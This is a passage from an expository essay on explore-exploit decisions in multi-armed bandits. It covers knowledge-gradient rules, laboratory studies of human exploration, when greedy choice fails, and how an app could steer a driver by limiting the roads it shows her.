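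Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, prove that even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline in their model. The payoff from a task arrives when she completes it, and she draws a new possible payoff each round from an unchanging distribution, so an extra round gives her another chance of a good draw. The driver's unknown road is different because its benefits arrive day after day, and waiting forfeits some of them. Heidhues and Strack also show that the timing of a person's choices can reveal little about her present bias.

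### Planning one lesson ahead

The knowledge-gradient rule describes someone who cares about the future but treats the current round as the last one in which she can learn anything. She assumes that from the next round on she will always pull whichever arm then looks best. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, write the score of arm a as

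score(a) = m(a) + H · E[best estimate after pulling a − best estimate now],

where m(a) is the arm's current expected reward and H is the total weight of the later rounds. With h undiscounted rounds left, H is h − 1. With endless discounting, it is γ/(1 − γ). The rule pulls the arm with the highest score, then repeats the calculation in the next round, so it may explore many times despite assuming each time that it will not.

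In the two-arm example, the safe arm scores 0.3. Pulling the unknown arm raises the best estimate by an average of 0.07, so it scores 0.1 + 0.07H, and the rule explores if H is above 2.86. This requires at least four rounds, or a γ above about 0.74. A perfect planner would have the same thresholds, because one pull reveals everything there is to learn.

The rule can fail with other arms. Suppose the safe arm gives a reward of 0.7 and the other is the noisy arm, with all success rates equally likely at the start. A success on the first pull would raise the noisy arm's estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, still below 0.7. No single result can change which arm looks best, so the expected improvement is zero, and the rule stays with the safe arm however many rounds remain. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 0.75. Over 100 rounds, a person who tries the noisy arm, drops it if either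 of the first two pulls fails, and otherwise stays with it would get 1.4 more reward on average than someone who never tries it.

Greater patience would not correct this mistake, because H is multiplied by zero. An observer could easily mistake it for myopia, but an app could not fix it by setting a deadline. A better remedy would be to treat several pulls of the arm as a single decision.

Too much patience can even lead the rule to choose a plainly worse arm. Edwards and colleagues prove that it sometimes pulls an arm that is worse than another for both exploitation and exploration. Suppose two noisy arms start out with all success rates equally likely. The first has failed once, so its estimate is 1/3, and the second has failed twice, so its estimate is 1/4. The first looks better and has been tried less. But one more failure would only bring it level with the second, so a single pull of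 the first arm cannot put the second ahead. A success on the second arm would raise its estimate to 2/5 and put it ahead. With seven or more rounds left, the rule therefore pulls the second arm. A chooser who follows the Gittins index never pulls an arm that is worse in both respects.

These failures depend on rewards having an upper or lower limit. With normally distributed rewards, one extreme result could always change the ranking, so the expected improvement from an uncertain arm is never zero. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) gives a more favourable result for problems in which the chooser runs a series of tests and only the final pick counts. In these problems, the knowledge-gradient rule is optimal when one test remains, and it finds the best option as the number of tests grows without limit. Zhang and Yu fitted a version of the rule to human choices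 in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*.

### Choosing between the models

The table gives the safe payoff below which each kind of person tries the unknown arm. The horizons are ten rounds long, ordinary discounting and the knowledge-gradient rule use γ = 0.9, and present bias uses β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9.

| Model | Parameters | Time-consistent? | Explores below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting | γ | Yes | 0.53 |
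| Fixed end date | h | Yes | 0.53, falling each round |
| Rolling horizon | h | No | 0.53 |
| Present bias, naive | β, δ | No | 0.17 |
| Present bias, sophisticated | β, δ | No, but she predicts her own behaviour | 0.38, perhaps after a delay |
| Knowledge gradient | h or γ | No, since each "last lesson" may lead to another | 0.53 |

Partial naivety needs a third parameter, the person's belief about her future β. Lattimore and Hutter give a general test for the second-to-last column. Weights are time-consistent only if the weights a person uses later are proportional to those her first plan gave the same rounds. If the weights depend just on how far away a reward is, only ordinary discounting passes this test, as the economist Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s.

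A fixed end date is the easiest model to use with regret, because regret already counts every round equally up to a horizon. With a fixed end date, however, always pulling the arm with the highest index is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives an example with two rounds and two arms, where the more uncertain arm has an expected reward of 0. The index rule switches to the less uncertain arm once that arm's expected reward passes 0.082, but switching is optimal only above 0.116. Still, in simulations with two arms and short horizons, the index rule and the optimal algorithm behaved almost identically.

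Ordinary discounting is less compatible with regret. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) describes research on discounted Bayesian bandits as a separate branch of the field. It connects the two branches for normally distributed rewards by showing that the Gittins index approaches a Bayesian version of the UCB score as γ approaches 1. The result is of little use for a person with γ = 0.5.

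Present bias raises a harder problem because regret is measured against an optimal policy. Yan, Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Value Maximization under Stochastic Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, explain that looking for such a policy makes little sense when a person's selves at different times disagree about what is optimal. They treat the selves as players in a game and look for an equilibrium, a strategy that no self wants to abandon if the others follow it.

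An analyst who still wants a single figure has to choose a benchmark. Lattimore and Hutter use the first self's weights. By that measure, the naive person in the example loses 0.19, because she expected 1.84 and gets 1.65. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that the loss is small if the weights are nearly consistent. O'Donoghue and Rabin set β to 1 when they judge how well a person has done, which puts the loss from never exploring at 0.43. Under ordinary regret, that loss grows with every round, without limit.

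## Are people more short-sighted than bandit algorithms?

In several large laboratory experiments, people kept choosing arms that looked worse. If they gave later rewards less weight than bandit algorithms do, they would have settled too quickly on whichever arm looked best. But these results don't show that people are patient, because a person can also pull a worse-looking arm by mistake, out of habit or because of a wrong belief, and the way laboratories pay people removes most of the reason to be impatient.

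### How often people pass over the arm that looks best

In the main experiment of *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*, 123 students each played one game with two arms for 100 or 200 rounds. The arms paid a point with fixed probabilities, 0.4 and 0.5 in some games and 0.6 and 0.4 in others. The students knew the number of rounds but not the probabilities, saw the full record of each arm, and earned cash for every point. Only two students always chose the leading arm, the one with the higher average so far, as a greedy player would. On average the students chose it 64.7% of the time, and more often when its lead was wide or the game was in its second half.

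To measure exploration, the researchers built a model called QCARE, for Quantal Choice with Adaptive Reduction of Exploration. In every round, each arm a gets a score,

score(a) = r(a) + ε/(n(a) + 1)^α,

and the player pulls the arm with the highest one. Here n(a) is the number of earlier pulls of the arm, r(a) is its total reward divided by n(a) + 1, and ε is a fresh random draw from a standard normal distribution. The random part shrinks as the player gains experience with an arm, and α sets how fast. At α = 0.5 the model is a form of Thompson sampling, and at very high values it is greedy.

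Suppose a player has pulled each arm 24 times, with 15 successes on one and 10 on the other. She picks the leading arm 62% of the time with α = 0.25, 76% with α = 0.5, and almost always with α = 1. After 99 pulls of each arm, with 60 and 40 successes, she picks it 67% of the time with α = 0.25 and 92% with α = 0.5.

α is not a discount factor. The score contains nothing about the rounds still to come, so it describes how often someone takes a worse-looking arm without explaining why.

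In very long games, α = 0.5 is best. With lower values, regret grows faster, but still more slowly than the number of rounds. Higher values increase regret far more, because a player can get stuck on the worse arm after a few unlucky pulls, and regret then grows almost in proportion to the number of rounds. In games of 100 or 200 rounds, players have less time to use what they learn, and the best α in simulations is generally above 0.5.

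The researchers estimated α for each student. A large majority of the estimates were below the value that would have earned the most on average, and many were below 0.5, so by this measure most students explored too much. The pattern recurred in replications and variants of the experiment. Including the main experiment, the studies covered 801 people and 109,800 choices. Practice rounds, higher stakes and a reminder of the remaining rounds did not remove the pattern.

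An online experiment in 2021 compared people with the optimal strategy. In each round, 215 US college students chose between two or three boxes of tickets, and a winning ticket paid $0.50. They knew that a box's share of winning tickets was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Some games lasted exactly 25 rounds. Others had a 96% chance of continuing after each round, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.96 set by the experimenters. With two boxes, an optimal player takes the box with the lower expected immediate reward in 3% of rounds. The students did so in 18% or 19%, depending on how the game ended. With three boxes, they did so in 25% or 30% of rounds, compared with an optimal 6%. The extra sampling did not help them find the best box. In the two-box game with a random ending, they chose it 73% of the time, compared with 82% for an optimal player.

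### Exploring without looking for information

The same students passed up information even when getting it would not have lowered their expected immediate reward. Suppose one box has produced one win and one loss, and another has produced three of each. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, but a player learns more by drawing from the first. A player who gives any weight to later rounds should choose it, and a fully myopic player should be indifferent. In ties like this, students who had not drawn from the less-tried box in the previous round chose it less than 20% of the time. Neither impatience nor random error can explain a figure so far below one half, so something else must have pushed them away from the less-tried box.

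One possible explanation is a dislike of uncertainty. In the slot-machine game of Sadeghiyeh and colleagues, students with only one free pull left picked the less-known machine about half the time, so on average they showed no aversion to uncertainty. Individual rates ranged from 19% to 84%, however, and some students may well have disliked it.

Inertia, the tendency to repeat the last choice, explains the ticket results better. The students were more likely to draw from a box if they had just drawn from it, even after allowing for every win and loss on each box. The experimenters fitted 14 existing strategies to each student's choices, then added rules with a bias towards repeating the last choice. Between them, two of these rules best described 164 of the 215 students (76%) and 43 of the 59 people in a later experiment. One of the two rules is myopic. It compares the boxes' expected immediate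 rewards, subtracts a penalty for switching, and makes the better-scoring box more likely to be chosen, but not certain. The other is the same but replaces the expected reward with a running estimate that moves a little towards each new outcome.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the myopic rule, which considers only the current round, can produce both results. Let the switching penalty be 0.15, and let the odds of choosing one box over another be e^(10d), where d is the difference between their scores. When the two boxes have equal expected rewards, the player switches only 18% of the time, so she appears to avoid the less-known box. When her current box is worse by 0.1, she still stays with it 62% of the time. The experimenters count every such choice as exploration, so she also appears to explore too much.

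Inertia may also matter in the QCARE data. The researchers fitted QCARE to the first three quarters of each student's choices and tested it on the rest. For a clear majority of students, it predicted those choices better than most rival rules did. The exception was a "hot hand" rule, under which a player tends to stay with an arm until it has failed several times in a row. QCARE predicted better than that rule for only 53% of students.

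Random error also contributes. In the ticket experiment, an otherwise optimal player would have to choose at random in 33% to 42% of rounds to match the students' rates of exploration. The QCARE researchers reach a similar view after considering whether their students were being cautious. An α slightly below the best value lowers the risk of getting stuck on the worse arm, but it also lowers average reward. A noticeable share of the students, however, had values so low that a higher α would have brought them both more reward and less risk.

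A low α can result from either deliberate or accidental exploration. The researchers simulated players who pick a random arm with a probability that falls over time, without considering what they might learn from it. The more slowly that probability fell, the lower the estimate of α.

Errors can nevertheless bring some of the benefits of patience. In the two-arm example, a fully myopic driver never tries the unknown road and loses an expected 70 over 1,000 rounds. If she chose at random in a third of the rounds, she would first try it in round 6 on average. Her expected loss would fall to about 57, even though she would keep making errors to the end. In simulations of the rules fitted to the ticket students' choices, removing only the randomness also lowered the average payoff, as did removing only the inertia.

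### Do people value information for later use?

In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014), the psychologist Robert Wilson and colleagues tested this with the horizon task, the game that Sadeghiyeh and colleagues later used. A fully myopic player would make her first free choice the same way whether she had one choice left or six. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing the two cases also controls for a person's general liking or dislike of ambiguous options, and for how erratic her choices usually are.

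Wilson and colleagues conclude that people explore both by seeking information and by varying their choices, and that they can control both. Later experiments support the idea that the number of remaining choices affects how people explore. In *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, players who could pick six apples in a row made a less familiar first choice than players with a short horizon, even when it had a lower expected value. The horizon accounted for about 6% of the variation in how familiar the first choice was, and its effect did not differ detectably between three age groups. In *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, people also chose options with lower expected values when they had a longer horizon.

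Choosing the option with the lower expected value does not prove a wish to learn, since people who choose more randomly will also pick it more often. Among the 82 students studied by Sadeghiyeh and colleagues, the increase in randomness was clearer than the increase in information-seeking. With six pulls left rather than one, 57 students chose more randomly, while 47 became more interested in the less-known machine. When the students had equal information about both machines, they picked the lower-paying one 29% of the time with one pull left and 36% with six. Ordinary errors should be equally common in both kinds of game, so the increase suggests some foresight, unless people concentrate less when they have five more chances.

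People show less sign of planning in long games. A player who explores to learn things she can use later should explore less as the end approaches, however much she has already learned. The QCARE researchers estimated α separately for the two halves of each game and found no robust difference. In the two-box ticket game, students who knew it would stop after 25 rounds took the worse-looking box in 16% of rounds 11 to 25, compared with 17% for students whose game might continue. The optimal rates were 2% and 4%. Perhaps people notice the horizon mainly when it changes from one short game to the next, as it does in the horizon task.

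Zhang and Yu looked for foresight by comparing how well different decision rules matched people's choices, using data from 451 people who each played 20 games with four arms and 15 rounds. The knowledge-gradient rule, which assumes that only one more choice can provide new information, matched individual choices better than the optimal strategy did. It also did better than ε-greedy and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a choice after a success and drops it after a failure.

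Zhang and Yu call the knowledge-gradient rule "partially myopic", but it is myopic only about learning. It gives every remaining round full weight, so its good fit is no evidence that people undervalue later rewards. The fit is also only weak evidence of foresight, because none of the rival rules combined the two features that mattered most in the ticket experiment: a general habit of repeating the last choice, and errors that become more likely when the arms look alike.

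The learner in the best-fitting version also has a mistaken belief. She is "forgetful", meaning that she acts as if an arm's success rate might be redrawn in any round, although the rates were constant within each game. Suppose she thinks that each arm has a 20% chance of resetting in every round, and that a reset arm has an expected reward of 0.5. If her estimate for an arm has fallen to 0.25, it rises to 0.42 after five rounds without a pull. She may then try the arm again, which looks like excessive curiosity. The same belief also makes finding a good arm seem less valuable, because she expects it to last only five rounds on average before it resets. In that respect the belief works much like a lower discount factor, so a person who holds it could appear impatient.

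A person's beliefs about untried arms also affect whether she explores them. Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2013), in *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits*, model a person who ranks arms by an upper credible limit, a value that she thinks an arm's true mean is unlikely to exceed. This limit resembles the UCB score but starts from her prior beliefs. Suppose a familiar arm is known to pay 0.6 and two people expect 0.5 from a new one. Their beliefs about the new arm's mean are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the first person and 0.05 for the second. If each uses the value that the mean has a 5% chance of exceeding, their limits are 0.66 and 0.58. Only the first person tries the new arm, though the two are equally patient.

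Reverdy and colleagues model human choice by adding random noise to the rule. In their experiment, with arms arranged in space, people's performance fell into a few categories, which the model could reproduce with changes to a small number of parameters. They also show that accurate prior beliefs can greatly reduce regret, while bad ones can leave a player much worse off than having no prior information. If a person explores too little because she is wrongly confident that the new arm is mediocre, better information could change her mind.

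### Why the laboratory may hide impatience

Points in a bandit experiment usually turn into money at the end of the session, so the player has no reason to prefer a point from round 1 to a point from round 100. Even someone with strong present bias should try to earn as many points as possible in total, and only the length of the game should affect how far ahead she plans. So the over-exploration in these experiments is compatible with under-exploration in everyday life, where people experience rewards as they arrive, as when a driver on a bad road feels the extra ten minutes while she is stuck on it.

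Rich and Gureckis (2019), in *Does a bias toward the present influence exploratory choice?*, note that laboratory studies have found both too much and too little exploration, while research outside the laboratory often finds too little. People learning a complex skill tend to stop improving unless a trainer prompts them to keep trying new approaches, and supermarket shoppers buy the same things for long stretches. Rich and Gureckis suspected that present bias was partly responsible for this lack of exploration. The shoppers' repeat purchases could also come from inertia like that of the ticket students.

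The experiment to test this idea used rewards that people consume as they receive them. Participants spent each 30-second period either watching a video they liked or doing a dull task of moving sliders on a screen. They could spin a familiar spinner with a known chance of winning video time, or try a new one and keep it if it was better. One group received each outcome straight away. The other received it a few minutes later and kept making choices in the meantime.

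The delay should remove the effect of present bias, since it puts every reward in the future. The naive present-biased person in the two-arm example would then explore at safe payoffs of up to 0.53 instead of 0.17. Present-biased people in the delayed group should therefore have tried new spinners more often.

Rich and Gureckis found no clear difference among 40 people online. They then ran a preregistered version in person with 100 people and excluded ten of them. This time an irritating noise accompanied the slider task and the delay was about five minutes. They again found no clear effect, and scores on an impulsiveness questionnaire did not predict exploration.

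A third experiment showed why these results are weak evidence about present bias. Thirty students repeatedly chose between watching the video first and doing the sliders first, and as a group they did not prefer the video first. They barely responded even when one option gave them ten more seconds of video. The rewards apparently created no present bias that a delay could remove. The second experiment was also too imprecise to rule out a large effect. The 95% interval for the delay's effect on the odds of exploring runs from about 20% lower to more than three times as high.

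Other rewards, such as soda, may be better for detecting present bias. Rich and Gureckis describe an experiment by Brown, Chua and Camerer (2009) in which thirsty people spent an income on soda over 30 periods. Participants drank more in total when the soda arrived ten minutes after each choice, which suggests the delay made them less present-biased. But the effect was significant only at the 10% level, and the task involved saving rather than exploration.

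Sadeghiyeh and colleagues instead measured people's discount rates separately and compared them with their choices in a bandit. Steep discounters were no less interested in the less-known machine when information was useful, but they played worse in general. They chose the better machine less often with one pull left (a correlation of −0.33), and with six pulls left they more often chose the lower-paying machine when they had equal information about both (0.27). Carelessness or impulsiveness could explain both the poor play and some of the impatient answers on the discounting measure. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* also found no connection between exploration and either personality or psychiatric assessments.

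### Telling impatience from other causes

The horizon task gives some evidence against complete myopia, since people change their first choice when they have more choices left. It is too short to reveal a person's discount factor. The excess of worse-looking choices in the laboratory has more to do with inertia and random error, and perhaps with a belief that the arms keep changing. An experiment or an app could separate these causes by changing one condition at a time:

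| Possible cause | What should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Impatience | She chooses the less-known arm when it costs nothing now, but refuses it when it costs a little |
| Present bias | She explores more when all rewards arrive later |
| Inertia | She favours whichever arm she pulled last, even if the records are equal |
| Random error | She picks worse-looking arms even on the last round, whether or not they are less known |
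| Uncertainty aversion | She avoids the less-known arm even on the last round |
| Wrong beliefs | She changes her choices after learning the true odds, or that the arms do not change |

A driver who takes the motorway every morning could fit several rows of this table. If the app treats her as impatient when she is following a habit, it may pay her to try a new road when one well-timed prompt would have been enough.

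## What happens when everyone picks what looks best now?

In the two-arm example, a fully myopic chooser never tries the unknown arm. Making her try every arm once at the start would help there but not in general, because one unlucky result can make her abandon the better arm for good.

Suppose a trip on either of two roads gives a reward of 1 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't. Trips go well with probability 0.7 on the better road and 0.5 on the worse one, and a driver has tried each road once. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, her trip on the better road went badly and her trip on the worse road went well. The better road's average is then 0, while the worse road's average will always stay above 0 because it includes a success. A greedy driver, who always takes the road with the higher average so far, therefore never takes the better road again and loses an average of 0.2 in every later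 round. This case alone adds 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to expected regret in each of those rounds.

Ties increase the chance that she settles on the worse road for good. If both first trips fail, which also has probability 0.15, she picks a road at random each day until one succeeds, then stays with it. The worse road succeeds first in 5 cases out of 12. That brings the total chance of settling on the worse road to at least 21%, and the long-run regret to at least 0.04 a round.

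*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) calls the case with one unlucky trial per arm a classic example. More early data makes this exact accident rare. If the driver starts with ten trips on each road, the chance that all ten trips on the better road fail is about 6 in a million. But she can also get stuck after much milder bad luck. There is a 4.7% chance that the better road succeeds at most four times in ten, and a 38% chance that the worse road succeeds at least six times. If both happen, she stays on the worse road as long as its average is above 0.4. Because its true mean is 0.5, there is at least an 80% chance that the average never drops to 0.4. Multiplying the three probabilities gives at least a 1.4% chance that she never returns to the better road.

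### Optimists, pessimists and other myopic choosers

*Bandit Social Learning* turns this argument into a general theorem. In its model, customers arrive one at a time, read the full record of earlier choices and rewards, pick one of two arms and leave. None of them has a reason to explore for the benefit of later customers. The theorem also applies to a single myopic person who remembers all her results, because she is in the same position each day.

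The customers don't have to be greedy. Each gives arm a a score anywhere in the range

average reward of a so far ± √(η/n(a)),

cut off at 0 and 1, and picks the arm with the higher score. Here n(a) is the number of earlier pulls of the arm, and η sets how far a score may stray from the average. At η = 0 everyone is greedy. Higher values allow for optimists, who use the top of the range, and pessimists, who use the bottom. They also allow for people who favour one arm, give recent results more weight, or choose at random when the two ranges overlap. Different customers may follow different rules.

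Suppose each arm starts with N₀ pulls and the arms' means differ by Δ. Up to constant factors, the probability that nobody ever picks the better arm is at least

√((1 + η)/N₀) · e^(−c(η + N₀Δ²)),

where c is a constant. The theorem assumes that the means are not too close to 0 or 1 and that N₀ is large enough compared with η. With fewer early pulls, a similar result holds under mild conditions, except that a limited number of customers may pick the better arm before the rest abandon it.

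The bound does not contain the number of rounds, T, so for a fixed η the chance of failure doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, and regret grows in proportion to T. For greedy customers and two arms with similar mean rewards, the bound falls only as 1/√N₀, so four times as much early data halves it. Mistakes between such arms also lose the least reward per round.

The proof follows the same steps as the ten-trip calculation. The better arm's early average falls below one threshold, and the worse arm's average stays above a higher one forever. If the thresholds are far enough apart, no score within the allowed range can reverse the order of the two arms.

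Optimists do better because an arm they have rarely tried keeps a large bonus, while the bonus of the arm they are using shrinks. With η = 1, the better road still scores 1 after a single failure. The worse road scores about 0.7 after 25 trips with an average of 0.5, so an optimistic driver will go back to the better road. But if the better road fails five times in a row (a probability of 0.24%), its score drops to 0.45, and the worse road's average can stay above that forever. At η = 2, the better road would have to fail nine times in a row for this to happen, which has a probability of about 2 in 100,000.

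This is why the chance of failure falls exponentially as η rises. *Bandit Social Learning* shows that no stronger general guarantee of failure is possible, because the regret of a population of optimists falls at the same exponential rate, apart from a term that does not grow with T. The UCB rule avoids the problem by increasing η with the length of the run. Its bonus of √(2 ln T / n) corresponds to η = 2 ln T, which is about 14 for 1,000 rounds, far above the fixed values in these examples.

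Only some customers need to be optimists. If a random one in 20 is as optimistic as UCB and the others stay within a range of similar width, regret still grows only with the logarithm of T, although the bound is about 20 times higher. The optimists try the better arm often enough for the shared record to show its quality, and the other customers then choose it too. This depends on people seeing one another's results, so a driver who never hears how an optimistic neighbour's trips went doesn't benefit from them.

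Pessimistic customers don't avoid this failure, because they penalise the less-tried arm most. When two arms are close and there is enough early data, the guaranteed minimum chance of failure for any mixture of pessimists is at least as high as for greedy customers, up to constant factors. In simulations with mean rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, or 0.51 and 0.49, failures were least common among optimistic customers, more common among greedy ones and most common among pessimistic ones.

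Correct prior beliefs don't prevent failure either. Suppose people expect 0.6 from one arm and 0.5 from the other, and the true means come from the distribution they have in mind. There is still at least a 10% chance that nobody ever tries the second arm. The expected difference between the arms starts at 0.1, and new evidence cannot change it on average. When someone first tries the second arm, the expected difference must be zero or negative. It can never be more than 1, so to keep the average at 0.1, the second arm must go untried at least 10% of the time. Nothing is lost when the untried arm really is worse, but if the prior gives every combination of means some minimum probability density, expected regret still grows in proportion to T.

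The students in the laboratory experiments don't fit this model exactly. The model's ranges narrow as data accumulates, so it rules out errors that continue at the same rate forever. Such errors would always bring a person back to the better arm eventually.

### When varied users do the exploring

Greedy choice can work well when the best arm differs from one user to the next. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies bandits in which the chooser sees a list of features X, called the context, before each choice. X could be a patient's medical history, for example. The expected reward of arm i is Xᵀβᵢ, a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights βᵢ. The greedy rule estimates the weights from past results and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward for the current user.

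Suppose half of an app's users drive lorries (X = 1) and half drive cars (X = −1). Rewards are measured relative to a typical trip, so a road that is good for lorries is equally bad for cars. The road with the higher estimated weight looks better for lorries, and the other looks better for cars. If early bad luck makes the back road look better for lorries when the motorway really is, the lorries take the back road and the cars take the motorway. Each road still gets half the traffic, so the results correct both estimates even though nobody explored on purpose.

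Bastani and colleagues call the general condition covariate diversity. It requires a positive number λ₀ such that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}]

is at least λ₀. The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} keeps only the users on one side of a dividing line, such as those for whom one arm currently looks better. The condition means that these users still vary in every direction, so their results reveal all the weights of the arm they use. It also ensures that each of two arms attracts at least a fraction λ₀/x² of users, where x is the greatest possible length of X, however wrong the current estimates are. In the example with lorries and cars, this fraction is one half. With two arms and some standard technical assumptions, Bastani and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's regret grows with the logarithm of T, which is the best possible rate.

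The example also shows why the guarantee covers only two arms. With three roads, lorries take the one with the highest estimated weight and cars take the one with the lowest. Nobody takes the third, so an early mistake about it may never be corrected. Covariate diversity also fails if a road can have a fixed advantage for everyone. Early bad luck could then make the better road look worse to both lorry and car drivers, as in the first example. Without covariate diversity, the greedy rule may still settle on the right choices, but it can also fail permanently.

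Since a designer may not know whether users are varied enough, Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm called Greedy-First. It starts out greedy and checks whether each arm is receiving sufficiently varied data. If any arm isn't receiving it, the algorithm switches to a standard method that explores.

Bastani and colleagues also cite a study on real data by Bietti and colleagues (2018), in which the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. This is good evidence that deliberate exploration is often unnecessary when contexts vary. It is weaker evidence about a person choosing by eye, because the greedy algorithm in such tests fits a statistical model to every past result, while a driver may not work out what a car's bad trip on the motorway implies for lorries.

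### When one arm's reward reveals another's

Even without varied users, a greedy chooser can succeed if the rewards of different arms are linked in a known way. Slivkins and colleagues determine exactly when the greedy chooser succeeds for any finite set of possible reward functions, where a reward function gives the mean reward of every arm.

Suppose the driver knows that the mean rewards of the two roads add up to 1.2. If she gets stuck on the worse road, she eventually learns that its mean is 0.5. The other road's mean must then be 0.7, so she switches. If she knows nothing about how the roads are related, the other road's mean could be 0.3, and she has no reason to switch.

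Slivkins and colleagues call the pair (0.3, 0.5) a decoy. A decoy is a possible reward function that makes an inferior arm look best and gives that arm its true mean, so pulling the arm can never expose the mistake. If the true reward function has no decoy, the problem is self-identifiable, meaning that the true mean of any inferior arm is enough to prove it inferior. The regret of greedy choice then grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, whatever data it starts with. If there is a decoy and the chooser starts with one noisy result from each arm, she has a positive probability of pulling the decoy arm forever, though this probability can be very small.

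The safe arm in the two-arm example is also part of a decoy when the unknown arm is good, because the safe arm pays 0.3 whether the unknown arm pays 1 or 0. There is no decoy when the unknown arm is bad, because seeing it pay 0 proves that it is inferior.

Self-identifiable problems are easy for almost any method, because an algorithm only has to stop pulling arms that the data has already shown to be inferior. These problems do not require deliberate exploration, so greedy choice succeeds.

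Most of the standard structures have decoys. Suppose the arms are departure times, and the driver knows only that similar times give similar rewards. She leaves at 8:00 every day and gets 0.5. This is consistent with rewards falling steadily on either side of 8:00, so she may never find out that leaving at 6:30 gives 0.7. Slivkins and colleagues prove that decoys exist in almost all problems with this kind of structure, and in almost all problems where the mean reward is a linear or polynomial function of the arm.

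Varied contexts remove the decoys only in some cases. If rewards are linear in the context and all arms share one set of weights, enough variety removes the decoys for any number of arms, because every result gives information about every arm. If the chooser knows only that similar users get similar rewards from similar arms, almost all problems still have decoys. To succeed, greedy choice seems to need both varied users and a formula that lets the chooser draw conclusions about arms far from those already tried.

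### Studying one option while using another

So far, a driver could learn about a road only by taking it or by drawing conclusions from another road. Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, consider what happens when people can earn from one option while learning about another, as when an employee looks into other jobs without quitting her own.

In Lizzeri and colleagues' model, an agent uses one of two projects at a time and divides a fixed amount of attention between them. Attention brings conclusive news about a project's quality at random times. She must give at least a share α of her attention to the project she is using. At α = 1 this is an ordinary bandit, in which she learns only about the project she uses. At α = 0 she is free to study either project. They prove that for any α below 1, the agent ends up using the better project, however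 heavily she discounts the future.

She does so because she gives up no reward now by studying the other project. An impatient agent may begin by studying whichever project she expects to give useful information soonest. As she becomes more certain about that project, studying it further is less useful, and eventually even she prefers to study the other one.

The two-arm example shows how much this can be worth. Suppose a driver can find out in one round whether the unknown road is good while still taking the safe one. She gets 0.3 in the first round and an expected 0.37 in every later round. The table converts each total to an equivalent sure payoff per round:

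| Discount factor γ | Must take the road to learn about it | Can study it from the safe road | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.335 | 0.035 |
| 0.74 | 0.300 | 0.352 | 0.052 |
| 0.9 | 0.343 | 0.363 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 | 0.367 | 0.369 | 0.002 |

The gain is largest at γ ≈ 0.74, where the driver is almost patient enough to try the road without help. It is smaller for a very patient driver, who would have explored anyway, and for a very impatient one, who cares little about what she learns. Lizzeri and colleagues also find the greatest benefit at intermediate levels of impatience in their model.

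At γ = 0, the driver has no reason to study either road because, by her own weighting of present and future rewards, she gains nothing from it. She also has no reason to refuse, and if she happens to learn that the unknown road is good, she will take it the next day. The model also assumes that studying a road takes no effort. If it does, the effort comes now and the benefit later, so an impatient driver may again decide not to study.

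Separation can also remove the disagreement between a patient app and an impatient driver. When α = 0, they learn nothing from using a road, so both would always use the one that looks best now. If good and bad news about a road also arrive at the same rate, the best road to study doesn't depend on the discount rate. An app and a driver with the same beliefs would then agree on which road to use and which to study.

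All of this requires the same person to stay long enough to benefit. Lizzeri and colleagues warn that a succession of short-lived agents may all study the project they can learn about quickly and never the one that could turn out best. Liang and Mu (2020) call this a learning trap. For example, visitors who each use a driving app for one weekend might all check the usual route for roadworks, and none look into a new route that takes weeks to assess.

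## What can an algorithm do by limiting the options a person chooses from?

An app that chooses which roads to show can get even an impatient driver to explore by leaving out the road she would otherwise take. As before, the menu shows k of the n arms, and the person picks one.

### Leaving out the safe arm

Suppose the two-arm example has a second unknown road, with its own 10% chance of giving a reward of 1 every round. The app shows the driver two of the three roads. The app's discount factor is again 0.9 and the driver's is 0.5, so if the app shows the safe road and an unknown one, she takes the safe one.

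The app therefore starts by showing the two unknown roads, and she has to try one. If it gives a reward of 1, the app keeps offering it and she stays with it. If it gives 0, the app shows the same two roads again. She now picks the one she hasn't tried, because an expected reward of 0.1 is better than a certain 0. If that road also gives 0, the app brings the safe road back.

The table compares this plan with two milder ones. As before, the middle columns convert discounted totals to equivalent sure payoffs per round.

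| What the app does | Value to the app (γ = 0.9) | Value to the driver (γ = 0.5) | Expected total over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows the safe road | 0.300 | 0.300 | 300 |
| Leaves it out for one round | 0.343 | 0.235 | 370 |
| Leaves it out until one road succeeds or both fail | 0.378 | 0.206 | 432 |

The last plan raises the long-run total by 44%, but its value to the driver, measured with her own weights, falls by almost a third. Most of the extra reward arrives in rounds that she gives almost no weight when she looks ahead from round 1.

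The same menus would benefit the naive present-biased driver (β = 0.5, δ = 0.9), who keeps postponing exploration. Her rewards, valued with the weights she uses today, total 1.65 if the safe road is always available and 1.94 if the app leaves it out.

This kind of steering depends on a small menu. To get a particular arm pulled, the app has to leave out every arm the driver likes better, and a menu of k of the n arms leaves out only n − k. Suppose she also knows a second safe road, which has a reward of 0.25. A menu of two can omit both safe roads, but a menu of three has to include one of them, and she will take it.

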